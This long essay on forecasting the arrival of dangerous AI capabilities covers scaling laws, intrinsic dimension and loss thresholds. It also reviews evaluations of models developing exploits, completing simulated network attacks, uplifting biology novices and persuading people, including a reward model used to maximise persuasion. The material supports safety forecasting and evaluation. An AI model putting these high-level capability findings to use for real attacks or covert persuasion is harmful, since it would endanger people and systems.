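The strongest evidence that the data themselves affect the rate comes from a different paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025). Yang, Guo and colleagues trained 420 models, each on one of seven programming languages. They used the same ten model sizes and six amounts of data for every language, so differences in the amount of relevant text cannot explain the results. Python had the highest exponents for both model size and data, while Rust, which has much stricter rules, had notably lower ones.

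Irreducible loss also differed between the languages and was lowest for C# and highest for Python. A fit that overestimates irreducible loss also tends to overestimate the exponent, so some of Python's apparent advantage could be an error. Still, if the differences in exponent are real, they show that exponents vary with the data even when every subject has the same amount, which a forecast from dimension requires. Yang and colleagues did not measure dimension, so whether Python's is lower than Rust's remains unknown.

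#### Reasoning that gets worse

Some skills may not follow a power law. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) enlarged mixture-of-experts models by adding experts while keeping the number active for each token fixed. Loss kept falling on the training text and on trivia and common-sense questions, but on school mathematics problems it fell at first and then rose.

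Mathematical performance was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, which suggests that the larger models had too little data for their size. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute at inference removed the pattern. A positive scaling exponent implies that loss falls with scale, so a forecast from intrinsic dimension would have predicted improvement where the largest of these models got worse.

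### Changing the rate by changing the data

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, found that the data exponent on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture of text and 0.18 for models trained without code. Halving the excess loss would take about 5 times as much data in the first case and 47 times as much in the second. Changing the training mixture should make little difference if dimension alone sets the rate of improvement on a task.

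The exact figures are uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from 52 existing models, in which size and data tend to grow together, so a fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained small models on mixtures that their formula predicted would be good or bad for three tasks. The good mixture did better every time. This confirms that choosing the right data helps, but it tests the level of the loss more than the exponent.

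Their results also make "relevant data" harder to define. Mathematical text was associated with a larger increase in the exponent for programming than code was. Similarity between subjects didn't explain which combinations helped, since code and mathematics were less alike than web pages and books, which showed no such benefit. Counting only exploits would therefore underestimate how much of the training data helps a model learn to exploit software.

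#### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed medical words and passages from the training text, keeping the rest of each document. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on medical text widened as the models grew. The largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in compute. Rathi and Radford interpret the widening gap as a lower scaling exponent for medicine.

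The medical test was the same for every model, so a dimension measured once with a standard model could not have predicted both rates. The manifold theory could still hold, because the filtered models may represent medicine differently and so have a different dimension. But a forecaster would then need to know what data a future model will be trained on, which removes much of the appeal of measuring dimension early. The experiment also removed nearly all medical text, so it does not show how much the exponent would change if a developer removed only half.

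#### A different rate or a head start

More data on a subject could make a model improve faster, or it could just put the model further along the same curve. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·log P + b·log S + c)))

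P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within each family.

In this formula, every topic follows the same curve, and a common topic starts further along it. Frequency therefore affects when a model learns a topic but not how steeply it improves, much as in the quanta theory. The varieties of English showed the opposite pattern, with frequency related to the slope but not to the starting point. One study measured accuracy and the other measured loss, so they could both be right. The difference matters for forecasting because a head start can decide which capability arrives first even when every subject improves at the same rate.

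### A test that researchers could run now

Held and colleagues released all 255 models, so researchers could compare intrinsic dimension with data frequency without training new ones. The following design is a proposal.

1. **Choose the subjects.** Collect exploit-related code, biology text and persuasive dialogue, along with at least seven harmless subjects such as cookery or contract law, because three are too few to test a ranking. Public security advisories and ordinary biology papers would be enough, so nobody would need to write anything hazardous. All the text should be newer than the three training collections, so that the models cannot have memorised it.
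2. **Measure dimension.** Run every sample through one fixed encoder, a model from outside the set of 255 that turns text into activations. Match the samples for length and variety of words, and use both TwoNN and maximum likelihood.
3. **Publish the prediction.** Rank the subjects by 1/d and make the ranking public before looking at any losses.
4. **Fit the exponents.** Measure the loss of every model on every subject and fit the exponents for size and data separately, with an allowance for irreducible loss.
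5. **Measure frequency.** Estimate the share of each training collection that belongs to each subject, and include related subjects in a second count.

A regression could then compare the two predictors:

α = b₀ + b₁/d + b₂ log f

f is a subject's share of the training text, and the b's are fitted constants. If dimension determines the rate, b₁ should be clearly positive after controlling for f. If the amount of relevant data determines it, b₂ should be positive and b₁ close to zero.

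Comparing subjects across three collections is more informative than comparing them on one, because each subject has one measured dimension but three different frequencies. If the exponent for biology changed substantially between CommonPile and DCLM, dimension could not be the reason. Ten subjects would give 30 exponents but only ten dimensions, so the evidence on frequency would be stronger than the evidence on dimension.

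Irreducible loss could distort the fits, but there is a way to check them. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), researchers retrained models with different data, architectures and settings, and found that the pretraining data determine how losses on different tests move together. They first estimate the irreducible loss on each test and then fit

excess loss on test y = K · (excess loss on test x)^κ

If both excess losses fall as powers of compute, κ is the ratio of their exponents. A κ above 1 means loss falls faster on y. κ serves the same purpose as Held and colleagues' ratio but allows for irreducible loss.

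The test might fail because the estimated dimensions are too similar. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) measured the activations of two Llama models as they reasoned through problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The maximum-likelihood estimate of intrinsic dimension was about 20 to 25 in every subject and at both model sizes. Under Sharma and Kaplan's formula, going from 20 to 25 dimensions more than doubles the parameters needed to halve the excess loss. But the estimators are unreliable for dimensions this high, and if an encoder gave every subject nearly the same dimension, the researchers would have no ranking to test.

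Researchers could run an easier test first. Yang and colleagues have already published exponents for seven programming languages, so researchers would only need to measure the dimension of code in each. Seven languages can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a match by chance is far less likely than in the comparison of SQL, web pages and TinyStories. Because the exponents are already public, the researchers would have to fix the encoder, sample and estimator before taking any measurements.

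If either test succeeded, that would support using intrinsic dimension to predict loss during pretraining. The released models are too small to exploit real software or guide laboratory work, so the tests could not show whether loss falling faster on exploit-related code leads to working exploits.

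## Whether a faster rate means an earlier arrival

Even a forecaster who knew the exponents exactly could not tell from them which capability comes first, because arrival depends on how far the loss has to fall as well as how fast it falls. In Held and colleagues' Nemotron-CC models, the exponent for humanities exam questions was about one and a half times the exponent for STEM, but humanities started at a much higher loss. If a loss of 2.0 counts as passing, a power law drawn through the first and last losses implies that STEM passes at about 8 × 10^18 operations and humanities at 2.3 × 10^19, nearly three times as much compute. With a threshold of 1.4, slightly beyond the range of the experiment, humanities would pass first.

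Performance on the faster-improving data sometimes overtakes performance on the slower-improving data within the range of an experiment. In the models trained on DCLM, Canadian English overtook Sri Lankan English at 3 × 10^19 operations.

### The scale-up needed to reach a threshold

Suppose that a model with N₀ parameters has an excess loss of e₀ on some subject, and that the capability arrives when excess loss falls to e₁, in a model with N₁ parameters. Excess loss follows A/N^α, so dividing its value at N₀ by its value at N₁ cancels the prefactor A:

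e₀/e₁ = (N₁/N₀)^α

Solving for the scale-up, and replacing α with 4/d, gives

N₁/N₀ = (e₀/e₁)^(d/4)

The dimension is in the power, and the distance still to cover is in the base. A forecaster needs both.

Suppose task X has dimension 20 and task Y has dimension 40. If excess loss has to fall by half on both, X arrives far sooner. If it has to fall by half on X but only by a fifth on Y, Y arrives first, although its exponent is half as large as X's.

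| Task | Dimension | Cut in excess loss needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | A half | 32 times as many |
| Y | 40 | A half | 1,024 times as many |
| Y | 40 | A fifth | about 9 times as many |

The two tasks tie when Y has to remove 29% of its excess loss, because Y then also needs 32 times as many parameters.

Errors in the estimated dimensions can change which capability arrives first. If the estimate for X is off by up to 30%, X's dimension is between 14 and 26, and X would need 11 to 91 times as many parameters. The same error for Y gives a range of 5 to 18 times. These ranges overlap, so X could still arrive before Y. An error of 30% is realistic, since Havrilla and Liao's estimate for The Pile rose by 29% when they switched from a small model to a large one.

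Date forecasts are less sensitive to errors in the dimension, d, than these multiples suggest. If model size grew tenfold every year, X would take 18 months, with a range of 13 to 23, and Y would take just under 12. The wait is proportional to the logarithm of the scale-up, which is proportional to d, so a 30% error in d causes only a 30% error in the wait.

The distance to the threshold is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on irreducible loss. Two refits of the Chinchilla results estimate irreducible loss at 1.82 and 1.91. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.10 on a subject with a dimension of 20, and the capability requires a loss of 2.00. If irreducible loss is 1.82, excess loss has to fall from 0.28 to 0.18, which takes 9 times as many parameters. If it is 1.91, excess loss has to fall from 0.19 to 0.09, which takes 42 times as many.

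Sharma and Kaplan in effect tested the threshold formula with their teacher-student tasks. They recorded the network size at which the loss reached 0.006, an arbitrary value that stood in for the randomness of real data. The logarithm of that size rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, so low-dimensional tasks did reach the threshold first. But every task had the same threshold, and all the teachers were random networks of the same kind. Persuasion and code exploitation have no common threshold, and models have not progressed equally in both.

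### From loss to success at a task

To set e₁, a forecaster has to know which loss corresponds to which level of ability. Held and colleagues used a two-stage method that the developers of the Llama 3 models had used earlier. They first fitted a power law that predicts loss on the correct answers from training compute, then an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from that loss. Fitting the second curve requires only each model's loss and score, so researchers can use any model with public weights, including models far larger than they could afford to train.

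Held and colleagues fitted both stages to their own models, including one with eight billion parameters, and checked the result on three outside model families (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3). Loss reliably predicted MMLU accuracy for the outside models too, although other researchers had described progress on that test as unpredictable.

The success depended partly on the question format, which made the curves more predictable and barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 81.3%, compared with 82.0% when models chose a letter and 57.7% when they never saw the options. Researchers studying exam questions can reasonably choose a format for its predictability, but a safety team cannot redesign a real attack to make it easier to forecast.

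Intrinsic dimension could replace only the first stage. A forecaster might use it to estimate how quickly loss on exploit-related code will fall, but the second stage requires models that have already begun to succeed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts from test scores are only a partial exception, because they predicted success from other abilities rather than from loss.

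#### Why success can jump

Loss falls even when a model's answer is only partly improved, but most capability tests give no partial credit. If a task has one correct answer, 100 tokens long, and a model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the chance that the model writes the whole answer correctly is e^(−100ℓ). With an intrinsic dimension of 20, each halving of the loss takes 32 times as many parameters.

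| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 0.08 | 0.03% |
| 32 times as many | 0.04 | 1.8% |
| 1,024 times as many | 0.02 | 14% |
| about 33,000 times as many | 0.01 | 37% |
| about a million times as many | 0.005 | 61% |

The loss halves at every step. The first step raises the success rate about 55-fold, from 0.03% to 1.8%, but a test with 20 attempts would probably show no successes either before or after it. The next step raises the rate to 14%, and observers would say the ability had suddenly appeared.

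Long tasks work in much the same way, with steps in place of tokens. If a task has n steps, each with a chance ε of a fatal error, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois similarly connects the feeling of sudden progress with falling error rates per step, which made the tools reliable enough to be useful.

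The number of steps can matter as much as the dimension. An agent has an even chance of finishing a task when the number of steps n is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the error rate per step, so a task with twice as many steps requires half the error rate. If the error rate falls in proportion to excess loss and the dimension is 20, the longer task needs 32 times as many parameters. The choice of threshold has an even larger effect. Under the same assumptions, requiring 90% success instead of 50% means cutting the error rate by a factor of 6.6, which takes about 12,000 times as many parameters. Two teams that agreed on every dimension could therefore publish opposite rankings if one counted a capability as having arrived when it worked half the time and the other waited until it worked reliably.

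Real agents do better than this arithmetic predicts, because they can notice mistakes and try again. Fithian found that 30-minute software tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones, which is also hard to reconcile with a constant error rate per minute of work. How much retrying helps depends on the task. An attacker can often fix a failed exploit and run it again, whereas someone who has lost another person's trust may not get another chance to talk to them.

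### Gains that pretraining loss does not show

The threshold formula assumes that models move along one curve, but the leading models have not done so since 2024. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who developed the 4/d formula with Sharma, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as they appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

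| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as a scaling law would predict. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scores higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

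Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the company's models became more capable. It concludes that nearly all of this progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

In the two-stage method, these techniques move the S-shaped curve. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to break problems down and check its results. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to catch an error, and tools let it run a program instead of predicting what the program would do. A model can then pass the same test at a higher loss, so e₁ rises. We can't use dimension to estimate how far it will rise, and Sharma and Kaplan doubted that their theory covered reinforcement learning.

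The speed of reinforcement learning seems to depend on quite different properties of a task. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of o3, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. An attempt at such a task could plausibly use a million tokens. If the only feedback is pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token.

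A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, about a twelfth as much. Reinforcement learning should therefore go quickly where attempts are short, a computer can grade them and the model already succeeds fairly often. A model could still improve slowly on a low-dimensional task that meets none of these conditions.

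Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining more weight. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many methods developers apply to a model mostly harness intelligence that the model gained by learning to predict a very large body of data. On that view, a forecast of pretraining loss would still give some information about what post-training can achieve. Lorica adds that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right. Pretraining may limit what a model can eventually do, while post-training determines how much of that ability it displays at a given time, which is what a forecast of arrival has to predict.

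### The acceleration of 2026

Pachocki's article also contains the best public record of how pretraining loss has changed at a leading company. It gives the log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All were tested before post-training, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

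The size of the change depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Even the low end conflicts with a single power law. If models grow by the same multiple each year, the excess loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller.

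Nobody outside OpenAI can convert the new rate into a scale-up, because the irreducible loss of the test code is unknown. Suppose the dimension is 20 and the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year. That fall corresponds to a 12-fold increase in parameters if the irreducible loss is 0.5, but about a 1,900-fold increase if it is 0.7.

There are several explanations for the break in the trend:

- **Catching up.** The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. In that case the steep part of the curve may not last.
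- **A measurement artefact.** Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this but doubts it himself... The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token.
- **A wider speed-up.** According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Each company tests on its own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the losses.

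Techkoll describes a research note in which three METR staff find that neither Epoch AI's index of general capability nor METR's own changed course when OpenAI's loss did. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that this ability can raise test scores while pretraining loss hardly moves. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's loss curve would have expected little progress before 2026 and a surge afterwards, but the indices show neither.

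The curve also covers only OpenAI's code. Even if loss on that code fell seven times as fast, the published figures don't show whether loss on biology papers or conversation did too.

### When a general speed-up leaves the order alone

Defenders of a ranking by dimension can reply that it predicts the order in which capabilities arrive, not the dates. If progress in every subject speeds up together, the capabilities arrive sooner but in the same order.

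The threshold formula shows when a faster rate means an earlier arrival. Suppose a better training method has the same effect in every subject as multiplying the number of parameters by m. In the earlier example, X then needs 32/m times as many parameters and Y needs 9.3/m times as many. Y still arrives first, whatever m is and however quickly it changes. Faster chips and larger computing budgets fit this description fairly well, as long as developers don't change what they train on.

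If the method helps X more than Y, X overtakes Y here once its multiplier is more than 3.4 times Y's. A large gap between the tasks makes their order harder to reverse. When both tasks have to halve their excess loss, Y overtakes X only if the method helps Y more than 32 times as much as X.

An improvement that seems to help both tasks equally can also reverse the order in which they arrive. Suppose excess loss has to fall by 50% on X and by 35% on Y before models succeed, and post-training then raises the excess loss at which they succeed by 25% on both tasks.

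| Task | Parameters needed before | Parameters needed after |
|---|---|---|
| X (dimension 20) | 32 times as many | about 10 times as many |
| Y (dimension 40) | about 74 times as many | about 8 times as many |

Both thresholds moved by the same percentage, but the number of parameters required for Y fell far more, because each percentage point of loss takes more parameters to remove when the dimension is high. A technique that eases every threshold equally therefore helps most with capabilities that improve slowly.

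Evidence from reasoning models suggests that speed-ups are uneven. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best reasoning models improved by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. But one of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. If so, the speed-up was uneven even within programming, where one would most expect it to be general.

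In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that the rate of improvement roughly doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist asks whether both speed-ups simply reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. A speed-up from reinforcement learning helps the subjects a company chooses to train on, so the order in which capabilities arrive would depend partly on those choices.

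The defenders' reply is more plausible for the acceleration in pretraining, since a better base model should help with most subjects. OpenAI could easily test it by measuring the same 13 models on biology papers and persuasive dialogue as well as code. If loss on all three began falling faster by a similar factor in early 2026, a ranking made in 2025 would at least have held through the largest change in pretraining on record.

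## What persuasion, code exploitation and biology have shown so far

The three dangerous capabilities are hard to put in order because evaluators measure them in different units. For code exploitation, they count the attacks that work. For biology, they compare models with specialists, or give models to novices in a laboratory and see whether the novices do better. For persuasion, they record how far people's opinions move.

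### Code exploitation

Much of the public record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. It sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. The best models two years later completed about half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

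The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a specialist would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

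Newer models beat the trend by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. If that length had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt, and each would take a specialist an estimated eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to show where the model's limit lies, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so the institute could not tell whether the trend had changed for good. The institute had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

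#### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Anthropic announced a large advance in both skills with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear advance in developing exploits but an uncertain one in finding flaws.

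For code exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some commentators had doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

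No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the leading models, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that wanted to search their own software, and more searching would have found more flaws even with an older model. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily audited, and other AI tools had already scanned it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

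Intrinsic dimension is unlikely to have predicted this split. Repairing and exploiting code both begin with reading the same programs, so a forecaster who had measured the dimension of the data would probably have expected the two skills to improve at similar rates.

The amount of data is a slightly better explanation. Public text probably describes more flaws than working exploits. If so, models should learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them, which fits Epoch AI's account of earlier models. But the amount of data doesn't explain why exploitation then improved so suddenly.

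A more promising explanation is that exploits are easier to check than suspected flaws. A computer can test an exploit by running it. In CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, an answer counts only if it crashes the flawed version of a program and leaves the repaired version running. To confirm a suspected flaw, somebody has to study it or build an exploit for it. Developers can use an automatic check as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they can train exploitation on a large scale with little human effort. This explanation is an inference, since Epoch AI did not test what caused the jump. The split between exploiting flaws and finding them may also be smaller than it looks, because the tests could have been too easy to reveal a large gain in finding flaws.

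#### From single tasks to whole attacks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In 2025, models could sometimes complete the easiest stage of one of the AI Security Institute's ranges but rarely the next two. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then described significant improvement on such attacks. A later version of the same model did better still, completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts and a range that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and had no defenders.

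In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for a much harder range called Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network that has no deliberately planted way in and whose security design outside specialists had reviewed. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models, as reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

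| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Success rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, but the two models were much closer on separate skills. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% at simulated network attacks. Average success at avoiding detection hardly changed, going from 51% to 52%.

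In cyberattacks, as in other long tasks, small gains on each step can greatly raise the completion rate. In a 20-step attack with no retries, raising success per step from 85% to 99% would raise the completion rate from 4% to 82%. A forecaster who tracked only completed attacks would have had little warning of this increase.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out limits to the Zero Energy result: the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

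#### Whether the capability has arrived

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability (*Safety overview*, 2026). Under OpenAI's criteria, a model earns that rating if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

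Other tests are less conclusive. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that contaminated training data can affect scores on public benchmarks. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. A forecaster who set the threshold at 90% would conclude that the capability had arrived if they used the public version, but that it was still some way off if they used the rebuilt one.

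### Biology

Models overtook specialists on written biology questions before they completed expert-level cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute's tests include more than 280 open-ended biology questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Models first scored higher than biologists with doctorates in early 2024. In mid-2024, they first beat experts at troubleshooting, which is working out why an experiment has gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to METR (2026).

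| Written test | Specialists | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions (AI Security Institute, 2025) | 38% | about 61% |
| Biology and chemistry troubleshooting (AI Security Institute, 2025) | 44% in biology | about 83% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio, 2026) | 21.6% | about 61% |

The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, found "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no distinct step forward. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. The same upgrade cut the median time for a complete attack on Zero Energy by nearly two-thirds. Biology scores may be levelling off because the remaining questions are exceptionally hard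 or ambiguous, so the scores do not prove that the underlying ability has stopped improving.

#### Written work and bench work

Answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying one out. To measure the difference, researchers compare novices who have access to a model with novices who have only the internet.

Models help a lot with work done entirely on a computer. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 with a scientific background on programming and multi-step computer tasks. Participants with models were roughly four times as accurate as those without.

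The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks represented parts of a complex virology workflow. About half the participants could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet.

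Four participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those without. With so few completions, the trial could not rule out that models more than double the success rate. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, but they grew less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

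A later analysis suggests that bad advice from the models partly explains the result, which many people took to mean that written advice cannot replace practical skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a planning decision that needed only a computer. In the original records, 56 of the 77 participants with models appeared to have got it right, but only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. If everyone without one failed for that reason, 12 of the 29 finished, and the success rate for the practical part was 41%.

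Models had often given wrong advice on that decision, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial with newer models could therefore show a larger benefit. The reanalysis doesn't show how much larger, because some participants with bad plans would probably have failed at the practical part too.

AI agents are still weak at choosing experiments, even when they don't have to run them. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked agents to choose the next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier results well, but the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday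 wet-lab science*, OpenAI explains that it built a test of everyday laboratory work because tests based on charts and images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments.

Models outscored specialists on written biology questions in 2024, but a year and a half later they gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. A forecaster therefore has to say which part of biology a prediction covers.

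### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model and rated it again. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

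#### Model size

Models became more persuasive with scale, but slowly. Each tenfold increase in training compute moved opinions by a further 1.59 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was 1.83 points when the researchers gave openly available models of different sizes the same post-training. It was only 0.32 points among models that companies had post-trained differently. The interval for that group ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so the experiments did not establish that scale had any effect there.

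#### Post-training and prompts

After OpenAI changed GPT-4o's post-training, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, which the researchers assume was the same size. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the newer version.

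The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The persuading model then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o. For models that companies had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Training models to copy successful conversations made no clear difference.

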